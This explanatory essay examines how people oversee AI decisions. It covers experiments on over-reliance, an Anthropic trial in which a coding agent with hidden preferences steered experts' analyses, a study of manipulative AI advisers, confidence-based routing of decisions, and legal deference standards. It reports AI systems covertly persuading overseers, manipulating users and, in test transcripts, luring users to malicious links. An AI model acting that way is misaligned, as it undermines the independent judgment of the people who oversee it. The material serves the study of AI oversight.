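The guidance was also poor. Experts examined the research questions suggested for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that on average only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The figure was 55% for the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants with guidance moved towards GPT-4's answer less than those without it when the answer was right, but just as much when it was wrong.

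In a preliminary study that allowed less time, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5 however they liked. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but the people it assisted were right only 69% of the time, so they must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. Other participants, who also saw short arguments for both answers, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

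The participants were not experts in the subjects, the models are old, and Recchia and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to expert judges or to stronger methods of oversight. The main experiment also did not have participants decide each question from scratch, because they did their research only after seeing GPT-4's answer. They gave an estimate beforehand, but it was little more than a hunch, and on average they put the probability of the right answer only slightly above 50%. A direct test would have half the participants do their research before they see the answer. That group might well score below 75%, since the questions were hard, but their agreement with the model would at least be independent evidence that it was right.

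### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In an earlier and much more hopeful experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI beat both the AI alone and people alone (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). Participants could question a language model while answering either exam-style questions or questions about a long story they had no time to read in full. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants did well partly because they cross-examined the model.

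Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not in the questions about stories.

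This fits a simple strategy in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise go with the model. The strategy would not have worked for the stories, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. The evidence is only suggestive, since hard questions also lead to longer conversations, and cross-examination may still have helped some people. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain part of the gain.

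A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work, without checking any of the model's answers. For example, on 100 questions with two possible answers each, a person might know 40 of the answers and guess the rest, which gives about 70 right. A model might get 80 right, with its errors spread evenly. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 + 48 = 88 right. The person has copied all 12 of the model's errors on the questions they didn't know, even though the score looks like successful oversight.

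Now suppose that people give a better model harder questions, and the person knows the answers to only 5 of them. If the model is again right on 80%, the pair gets 5 + 76 = 81 right, only one more than the model alone. When the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores exactly what the model scores. The strategy catches errors only on questions where the person didn't need the model, so it fails as oversight when people start relying on the model for things they can't do themselves.

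Older research supports this. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI, but when people were better, the combination did better than either alone. Combining people and AI tended to make decisions less accurate but improve results on tasks that involved creating content.

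The average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the experiments from 2022 and 2023, so it is not inevitable. All 106 experiments also used systems that are now several generations old. But if the pattern still holds, AI progress makes it worse for overseers, because people outperform AI on fewer and fewer tasks.

### When both answers are defensible

Unlike the questions in these experiments, many judgment calls have no right answer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI developers delegate research and decisions to agents. It warns that a person's formal approval may not amount to a human decision, and cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had covertly favoured.

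That trial comes from *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, an Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. Each specialist worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for about an hour and had to recommend whether to expand or end a programme that gave farmers advice.

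The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost
- whether to adjust for existing differences between farms or to compare how they changed over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to weight farms by production or count each one equally

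For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. This change with the coin is a better measure of the agent's persuasion than the 86%, because participants would have picked the favoured option half the time by chance.

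The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, whose effect was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory. If it is right, an overseer who accepts the agent's measurements and methods and decides only the last question afresh may reproduce the agent's conclusion.

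Most participants were unaware of the influence, or at least didn't report it. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. An organisation therefore can't find out whether its overseers are deferring just by asking them, and hiring senior people won't solve the problem.

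Nobody made an error by going along with the agent, because both options were defensible. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. These results should please someone who only wants a competent analysis, but they reveal very little about whether a second expert would have reached the same conclusion.

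The problem grows if many teams use the same agent. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues gave the agent no preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams could then reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as strong confirmation, even though they had in effect all consulted one adviser.

The result may overstate what happens in ordinary reviews. The agent had instructions to take a side, the study used only one task, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. They were also building an analysis with the agent, which gave it more chances to influence them than it would have with an overseer reviewing finished work.

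In a second experiment, some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options, one of them the best, before and after talking to an adviser. In financial choices, people shifted towards a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with a manipulative adviser and in 28.3% with a neutral one. Even so, 86.8% of the people with the manipulative adviser called it helpful, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Giving the manipulative adviser established persuasion tactics made little difference to the shifts (59.6%).

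### Does deciding first help?

In 77% of decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. When participants took a side first and the agent then disagreed, 60% of them switched. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed, compared with the agent's 72-point effect on choices overall. Having a view beforehand therefore seems to weaken the agent's influence but leave most of it in place. This is uncertain because the trial didn't assign people to decide first, and those who did may have known or cared more about the question.

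In the manipulation experiment everyone rated the options first, and many still changed their minds. Recchia's participants also began with their own estimates. So forming a first impression before looking at the agent's answer is probably not enough. Overseers should examine the evidence properly before reaching a first verdict, and that verdict should still carry weight after they see the agent's decision. None of these experiments tested that combination, and the main argument for it is that an answer can't anchor someone who hasn't seen it.

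Overseers can use less demanding measures when a case doesn't justify deciding again from scratch. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the person's view first or present the best argument for each option, and KIberblick advises people to note which way they lean before they write a prompt. These habits are sensible, but people can still drift towards the agent's answer afterwards.

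To decide a matter again from scratch, an overseer must also be able to do the work. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and as a result they finished less of the test. If an organisation gives its experts no extra time, they have to choose between finishing the work and checking it.

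Deciding a matter again from scratch is slow and tires reviewers, so most organisations can do it for only a few decisions. The outdoor shop might do it for every account deletion, and for a random sample of refunds to find out whether its staff really examine the AI's decisions in ordinary reviews.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing this by measuring how many seeded errors people override. That works for bad decisions, but it can't show whether overseers think for themselves when both answers are defensible. To test that, the shop can compare how often overseers disagree with the agent when its answer is hidden and when they see it first. If they disagree on 20% of claims in the first case but only 4% of similar claims in the second, they are deferring on most of the claims where they would otherwise have disagreed.

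## Sending only the doubtful decisions to a second decision-maker

Suppose the outdoor shop's agent also reports how confident it is in each refund decision. On 800 of the 1,000 claims it reports high confidence and gets 790 right. On the other 200 it reports low confidence and gets 130 right, for 92% overall. The overseer, who is right 85% of the time, would get 700 of the first group right and 150 of the second. If the shop lets the confident decisions stand and has the overseer decide the doubtful ones, 940 decisions are right. Errors fall from 80 to 60, even though the overseer is less accurate than the agent on average and looks at only a fifth of the claims.

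The gain from routing equals the share of decisions routed, multiplied by the difference between the two decision-makers' accuracy on those decisions. Here that is 20% × (75% − 65%), or 2 percentage points. The overseer's accuracy on the other 800 claims doesn't affect this gain. But doubtful claims tend to be hard for everyone. If the overseer had got only 120 of the 200 right, errors would have risen to 90.

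Computer scientists study two versions of this problem. In *selective prediction*, a model abstains when it isn't reliable enough. In *learning to defer*, whether the system hands over a case also depends on who would receive it, so the system may keep a hard case that the person would handle even worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) for the first idea, and Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for the second.

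### How to set up routing

1. **Get a confidence score.** The shop can ask the agent how sure it is, or run it several times on the same claim and count how often it reaches the same decision. If 18 of 20 runs refuse the refund, the score is 90%.
2. **Check the calibration.** The shop takes past claims whose right answers it knows, groups them by score and compares each group's score with its accuracy. If the agent is right on only 75% of the claims it scores at 90%, the shop can treat a score of 90% as 75% from then on.
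3. **Check that the score separates right decisions from wrong ones.** An agent that reports 92% on every claim and is right on 92% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't tell the shop which claims to send on. A common measure of separation, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score gets 1 and a useless one gets 0.5.
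4. **Set a threshold.** The overseer decides a sample of past claims too. The shop tries out different thresholds and picks the one that would have produced the fewest errors, or the least costly ones if some errors do more harm than others. It then tests that threshold on *held-out* claims, which it didn't use to choose it, because the best-looking threshold owes something to luck.
5. **Route the claims and keep checking.** Claims at or below the threshold go to the overseer. So should a few random claims from above it, since otherwise the shop will never find out about errors the agent makes confidently.

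Recalibrating is fairly easy when past answers are available. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (described below), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used it to cut the average gap between an AI's confidence and its accuracy from 18 percentage points to 8. Poor separation is much harder to fix, because relabelling the scores doesn't distinguish right decisions from wrong ones that got the same score.

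### An experiment in checking facts

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. The reference judgment was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

The AI in the test was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

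The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 online workers who checked the same sentences without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with five or six votes per sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of right answers.

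| | AI decides everything | People decide the doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 confident sentences | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| 280 doubtful sentences | 169 | 200 |
| All 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

This result is better than most combinations of people and AI achieve when the AI is the stronger of the two. Routing worked because people took over only about 15% of the sentences, where they were stronger than the AI.

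The gain of 1.6 points is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results for. They acknowledge this as a key limitation. Several other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. Part of the gain came from having several people vote. In a later round, individual workers were right on 67.3% of the doubtful sentences, and an organisation that paid for only one opinion on each would have gained about 1 point.

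### What to show the second decision-maker

The people in that test didn't see any of the AI's work. Jain and colleagues next asked whether seeing some of it would help people with the doubtful sentences, even though the AI was worse than they were on those. They divided new sessions among ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output.

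The table shows how often individuals were right in three of the groups.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

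The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but it led people to repeat so many of the AI's errors that overall they did only slightly better than with no help, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw a verdict with a confidence score also did significantly worse than the unaided group when the AI was wrong. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that could have been chance.

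This fits the previous section's point about confirmation bias. Someone who reads "inaccurate" followed by three paragraphs of argument can look for reasons to agree, but if they read a quotation, they still have to decide what it shows.

Two other displays neither helped nor misled people much. One gave only raw search results. The other showed two complete AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, and people who saw it scored 64.9%. The model had no training in arguing both sides, and many participants may have skipped the display because it contained twice as much text as any other.

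Warnings didn't prevent over-reliance. Every display warned people that the AI's work could be misleading, and Jain and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for getting at least 80% right. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. People also took longer per sentence with every display than with none.

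### The help stopped helping

Jain and colleagues collected more votes from people who could see the quotations, to find out what the quotations would add to routing. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

Some of that rise probably came from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again and were getting better at the task. In a final round, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Sending the doubtful sentences to these practised people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations, so the quotations made almost no difference. The fullest display, with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

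Much of the theory of learning to defer treats a person's skill as fixed. Here skill rose over a few rounds, and it can also fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a before-and-after study of doctors who used AI routinely in colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it routinely to 22.4% afterwards. This type of study can't rule out other causes. Still, an organisation that never revisits its threshold is relying on a comparison between an AI and a person who may both have changed.

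The best starting point is to show the refund overseer the photographs, the order date and the relevant line of the policy, but not the agent's draft refusal. On some claims, the shop could also withhold the agent's selection of evidence to see whether that selection is still useful.

### A harder test, and a much smaller gain

Xu and colleagues, in another study led by Jain, tried routing on a far more varied set of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories, web research and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They left out one source because the AI was right on 98% of it. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to calibrate the scores and set thresholds, then tested the routing on the other 952.

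The AI got 68.9% of the test questions right, while the majority vote of ordinary online workers got 49.9% right. The best routing rule got 69.3% right, a gain over the AI alone of 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that sent people exactly those questions would have raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of that gain, because low confidence didn't identify those questions.

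Sending a doubtful decision to a second decision-maker can backfire because the question may be hard for both. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the AI was right 19.3% of the time and the online workers 12.5%. An AI would be right to report low confidence on these questions, but passing them to a layperson would make a correct answer less likely.

Across the whole benchmark, the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.80, but on the three sources of deception transcripts the AUROC was only about 0.50. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating or adjusting the confidence score, and none did noticeably better than chance on these transcripts. The AI was often wrong about whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously, and it was just as confident then as when it was right. Its confidence scores would therefore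 not have helped an organisation that uses routing to catch misbehaving agents decide which verdicts to check.

### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's lead over people on all items | 7 points | 19 points |
| Accuracy on the least confident items | People 71.3%, AI 60.5% | People 35.2%, AI 37.7% |
| Threshold tested on held-out items | No | Yes |
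| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

The second row matters most because routing can't help much unless people beat the AI on the decisions they receive. In the second experiment, people did slightly worse than the AI even on the questions where it was least sure, though that comparison covers only 122 questions. A careful layperson can check a fact online but usually can't work out a chemical synthesis.

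The results agree more closely when the task is similar. On one of Xu and colleagues' sources, a set of factual questions that people could research on the web, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found. That gain is only three questions out of 180, but it suggests that the choice of tasks explains much of the difference. The first experiment's unusually careful confidence score, based on up to 50 runs of a model trained for that one task, may explain some of the rest. Testing on held-out questions also removed an advantage that the first experiment had.

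The type of question might sometimes be a better guide than confidence to which decisions should be sent on. In one set of deception transcripts, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. Xu and colleagues suggest sending questions about social manipulation to people and leaving technical threats to AI. They found this pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards, so it needs testing on new cases.

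### Two more ways of helping the reviewer

Xu and colleagues also tested giving people help on the questions where the AI was least confident. First, they showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI got right, where people gained 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, people gained 5.3 points, which could be chance, and they adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time.

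Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It is milder than in the fact-checks, where a full display made people clearly worse when the AI was wrong. Offering a second answer may have reduced it, though people tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

The other method had the AI break each question into about nine smaller ones and ask people only about those it was unsure of. This helped with questions that required looking up several separate facts, but the method got every answer wrong on the deception transcripts. In one transcript, a tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and the AI broke the case into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A shop that let its agent choose what to ask the overseer would run the same risk. The overseer might confirm the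 purchase date, the model of boot and the depth of the tread without considering whether the refusal was fair.

### Using risk to decide how much review a case gets

The largest real-world test of a similar idea comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10, so the AI never cleared a scan by itself.

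*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) gives the numbers behind this rule from about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reading is far more likely to prevent a missed cancer if the scan is in the top group than if it is in the bottom group. In the full trial, only 7.2% of scans scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 against 109,692). They also found more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262, or 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. False alarms were about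 equally common, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the other.

These figures can't show how many cancers the single readers missed. Some of those would later be diagnosed between screening rounds, as *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

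Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. That comparison may overstate the benefit, because the AI group had 65 more cancers in total, counting interval cancers, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. Screening probably found many of the extra cancers early, and some might never have caused illness. Sánchez notes that the trial wasn't designed to measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths.

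The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's work. They saw the risk score from the start, and for riskier scans they could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues expected the score to bias the readers and hoped this would help, since a radiologist who knows that a scan is high-risk should look harder. The readers first examined each scan without the marks, which probably limited over-reliance. They didn't follow the AI blindly. They were told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 38.9% of these women.

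Other ways of using AI in screening have produced smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the number of cancers found rose by about 4%.

The Swedish score measures the likelihood of cancer rather than the AI's confidence. The AI may be sure about a scan it scores 10, but cancer is likely in that scan, so a careless reading could do great harm. A shop can consider both confidence and potential harm. It might send doubtful refunds to one overseer and every account deletion to two, even when the agent reports 99% confidence.

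### Doubtful or merely debatable?

Confidence scores are harder to interpret for judgment calls than for factual questions, such as whether a sentence is accurate or whether a woman has cancer. Suppose the shop runs its agent 20 times on the claim for the peeling boots, and the agent refuses 11 times and pays 9 times. The split may mean that the agent is struggling with a question a good shop assistant could answer, or that competent assistants would disagree about the boots too. Sending the claim to the overseer corrects an error only in the first case.

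The shop can find out which is more common by having several experienced assistants independently decide a sample of the low-confidence claims. If they mostly agree with one another, routing is worthwhile. If they split as the agent does, the shop could let the agent's decisions stand, or make the policy clearer if it wants to treat similar customers alike.

High confidence can mislead as well. In the farming analysis in the previous section, the agent nearly always chose the same options when left to itself, although others were defensible. A confidence score based on repeated runs would have been high, so nobody would have sent those choices to a second person. Agreement between runs shows that an agent is consistent, but it can still settle an open question the same way every time without anyone having decided that it should.

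## Checking whether a decision was reasonable

An overseer who reviews decisions for reasonableness has to uphold some that they would have made differently. They therefore need evidence beyond their own disagreement that a decision was unreasonable. Courts look for that evidence mainly in how the decision-maker reached the decision.

In 1981, US road-safety regulators scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. They concluded that the rule might save few lives, because most carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that people could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found this decision arbitrary, largely because the regulators had never considered simply requiring airbags. The Court sent the question back to the regulators and required them to consider that option, but didn't decide whether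 airbags were worth the money.

### The legal tests

*State Farm* is still the leading statement of arbitrary-and-capricious review. A court overturns an agency's decision if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reached a result too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

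Automated systems have made the first two mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* describes an Arkansas algorithm that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", and an Amazon hiring model that penalised résumés containing the word "women's".

Appeals courts use related tests for trial judges. They review findings of fact for clear error. Under *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), if the evidence supports two views, choosing one can't be clear error, even if every appeals judge would have chosen the other. For discretionary decisions, such as whether to grant a new trial, the Ninth Circuit adopted a two-step test in *United States v. Hinkson* (2009). The appeals judges first decide for themselves whether the trial judge used the right legal rule. If so, they ask only whether the trial judge applied it in a way that was illogical, implausible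 or without support in the record.

*Skidmore v. Swift* (1944) sets a weaker standard than deference. Workers who stayed overnight at a packing plant to answer fire alarms wanted overtime pay, and a labour official had published views on such cases. The Supreme Court held that those views didn't bind judges but could persuade them. Their weight depended on how thorough the official had been, how sound the reasoning was, and how well it matched the official's earlier and later positions. An overseer who decides a case personally can weigh the agent's reasons the same way, ideally after recording their own first verdict.

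From 1984, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, courts went further and accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law it administered, as long as that reading was reasonable. Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" (quoted in Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they can still give weight to an agency's reading under *Skidmore*, and they still defer to agencies on many questions of fact and policy.

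The distinction between what a rule means and how it applies to a particular case is useful for overseeing an agent. If a refund agent starts treating all damage from rucksack straps as ordinary wear, it has in effect written a rule for thousands of customers. The shop should decide for itself whether it wants that rule. It can then be more lenient when reviewing how the agent applies the rule to individual cases.

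In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), Canada's Supreme Court instead made reasonableness the normal standard even for an official's interpretation of the law. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and an official cancelled his citizenship under an exception for children of foreign governments' representatives. The court found this unreasonable because the official had overlooked strong evidence that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity. Canadian judges start from the official's reasons and ask whether the reasoning is coherent and respects the relevant facts and law. They try not to work out their own answer first and compare the official's with it. They also expect fuller reasons when a decision could do a person more harm. The same rule would be sensible for an AI agent that can delete accounts.

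### When the decision-maker has a stake in the answer

A conflict of interest can weaken deference, as it does in US law on employee benefit plans. Under *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), judges decide disputed claims afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion. If it does, judges check whether the administrator abused that discretion, taking any conflict of interest into account.

In *MetLife v. Glenn* (2008), the insurer had a conflict of interest because it both judged disability claims and paid them. It had encouraged Wanda Glenn, who had a heart condition, to tell the government that she couldn't work, and it then received most of the money she won. Later it decided that she could work and stopped her benefits. It had stressed a medical report that favoured refusal, played down others that didn't, and failed to give its own experts all the evidence. The Supreme Court upheld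 a ruling in Glenn's favour. It said that a conflict should count for more when an insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less when the insurer has kept its claims staff away from its finances or penalised wrong decisions whether they helped or hurt the claimant.

An agent has a similar conflict if its instructions or training reward it for keeping refund costs down. Its refusals then deserve closer review than its payments. An agent that the shop scores on customer satisfaction has an incentive to pay too readily. The shop can reduce both problems by leaving refund totals out of the agent's instructions and giving equal weight to wrong payments and wrong refusals.

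### Do stricter standards change who wins?

Two studies counted how often US courts accepted agencies' interpretations of the law while *Chevron* was in force. Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) covered appeals courts from 2003 to 2013, and Eskridge and Baer's *The Continuum of Deference* (2008) covered the Supreme Court from 1984 to 2006.

| | *Chevron* deference | *Skidmore* weight | No deference |
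|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals courts | 77.4% | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Supreme Court | 76.2% | 73.5% | 66.0% |

The standard seems to matter enormously in the appeals courts' figures but only a little in the Supreme Court's. Neither set shows what would have happened to the same cases under a different standard. Judges who already agree with an agency may choose to cite the more deferential standard. People who expect deference may challenge only the agency's worst decisions, and an agency that expects deference may take bolder positions. Both would lower the agency's win rate.

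A shop has the same problem if it compares the override rates of an overseer who gets difficult claims and one who gets easy ones. But unlike courts, it can randomly assign similar claims to different levels of review and compare the errors that remain.

### The law's reasons for deferring, applied to an agent

Appeals courts defer to trial judges partly because trial judges have heard the witnesses, as in Baker and Kornhauser's model. An AI agent that handles refunds seldom has this advantage over its overseer, who can open the same photographs. The argument for deferring is stronger when an agent has spent hours testing a program and left only a short log of what it saw.

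Judges also defer to expertise they lack. An AI agent may well have more expertise than its overseer, but the shop needs to measure that expertise on the kind of decision in question. Being right on 92% of refunds doesn't show that an agent is good at detecting fraud.

Finality matters because people act on decisions. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up, because customers could reasonably believe it. Similarly, a shop may be unable to take back a refund its agent has promised. This argument supports deferring to an agent's decision to pay much more than to its decision to refuse, which the shop can usually reverse without disrupting anyone's plans.

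The remaining reason to defer is that review takes time and effort. This applies fully to AI agents because they can make thousands of decisions a day. But it only justifies reviewing fewer decisions, and doesn't make the unreviewed ones any better.

Human officials also work under safeguards that agents lack. The Regulatory Review points to oaths of office, whistleblower protections and public records laws, which encourage officials to be honest about how they decided. So an overseer who borrows a legal standard should check that the reasons for it apply to an agent before giving the agent the benefit of the doubt that a trial judge receives.

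### Why defer to a bot?

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Judge Schlegel asks, "why would we ever give deference to a bot?" A human judge can explain how they weighed the evidence, but nobody can see how an AI model weighed it, and an appeals court usually can't examine the training data for bias. Schlegel therefore sees a strong argument for appeals courts to decide even questions of fact afresh when AI had a part in them. Schlegel concedes that this would mean more work and slower cases, and that the standard might change as AI becomes easier to explain.

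The objection undermines deference based on closeness to the evidence, but an organisation can also defer because it expects fewer errors that way, even if it has no respect for the bot. In the earlier refund example, full re-decision raised errors from 80 to 150.

In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude argue that courts should examine an agency's use of AI more closely when the law leaves the agency many value judgments, when AI writes the substance of a rule instead of finding documents, and when the rule affects people's rights or safety. They accept that courts usually defer more to an agency with broad discretion, but argue that such an agency should take more care with AI because Congress entrusted those value judgments to it.

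Value judgments are difficult for overseers because competent people disagree about them most, and an overseer who re-decides them corrects few errors. If a shop cares whether customers or profit margins come first, it would do better to say which in its policy.

Caputo suggests that agencies should earn deference through audits. Under "deference to audit", courts would verify that an agency had tested its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. The agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. An important enough change to the model would require new procedures, much as a change to a rule does. One evaluation could support many decisions, so the work of oversight could grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

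This is a good answer to Schlegel, because an audit can show that a system works even if nobody can explain how. Audits have limits, though. If a shop audits the agent's decisions on 300 claims and finds 24 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 5% and 12%. If only 20 of those claims involved climbing ropes and the agent got them all right, its error rate on ropes could still be as high as 14%. An audit also can't show whether the agent ignored the crucial photograph in today's claim. The shop can use audits to decide how closely to review each type of claim, and still check individual decisions for obvious failures.

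### A review that failed

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded. Two staff members from DOGE, a body the president created to cut spending, led the process. For many of the grants, one of them pasted a short description into ChatGPT and asked whether it related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. That person didn't define DEI for the chatbot, and neither staff member read the grant applications.

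In May 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them (McMahon, 2026, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). The judge also permanently barred the government from giving them any effect, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

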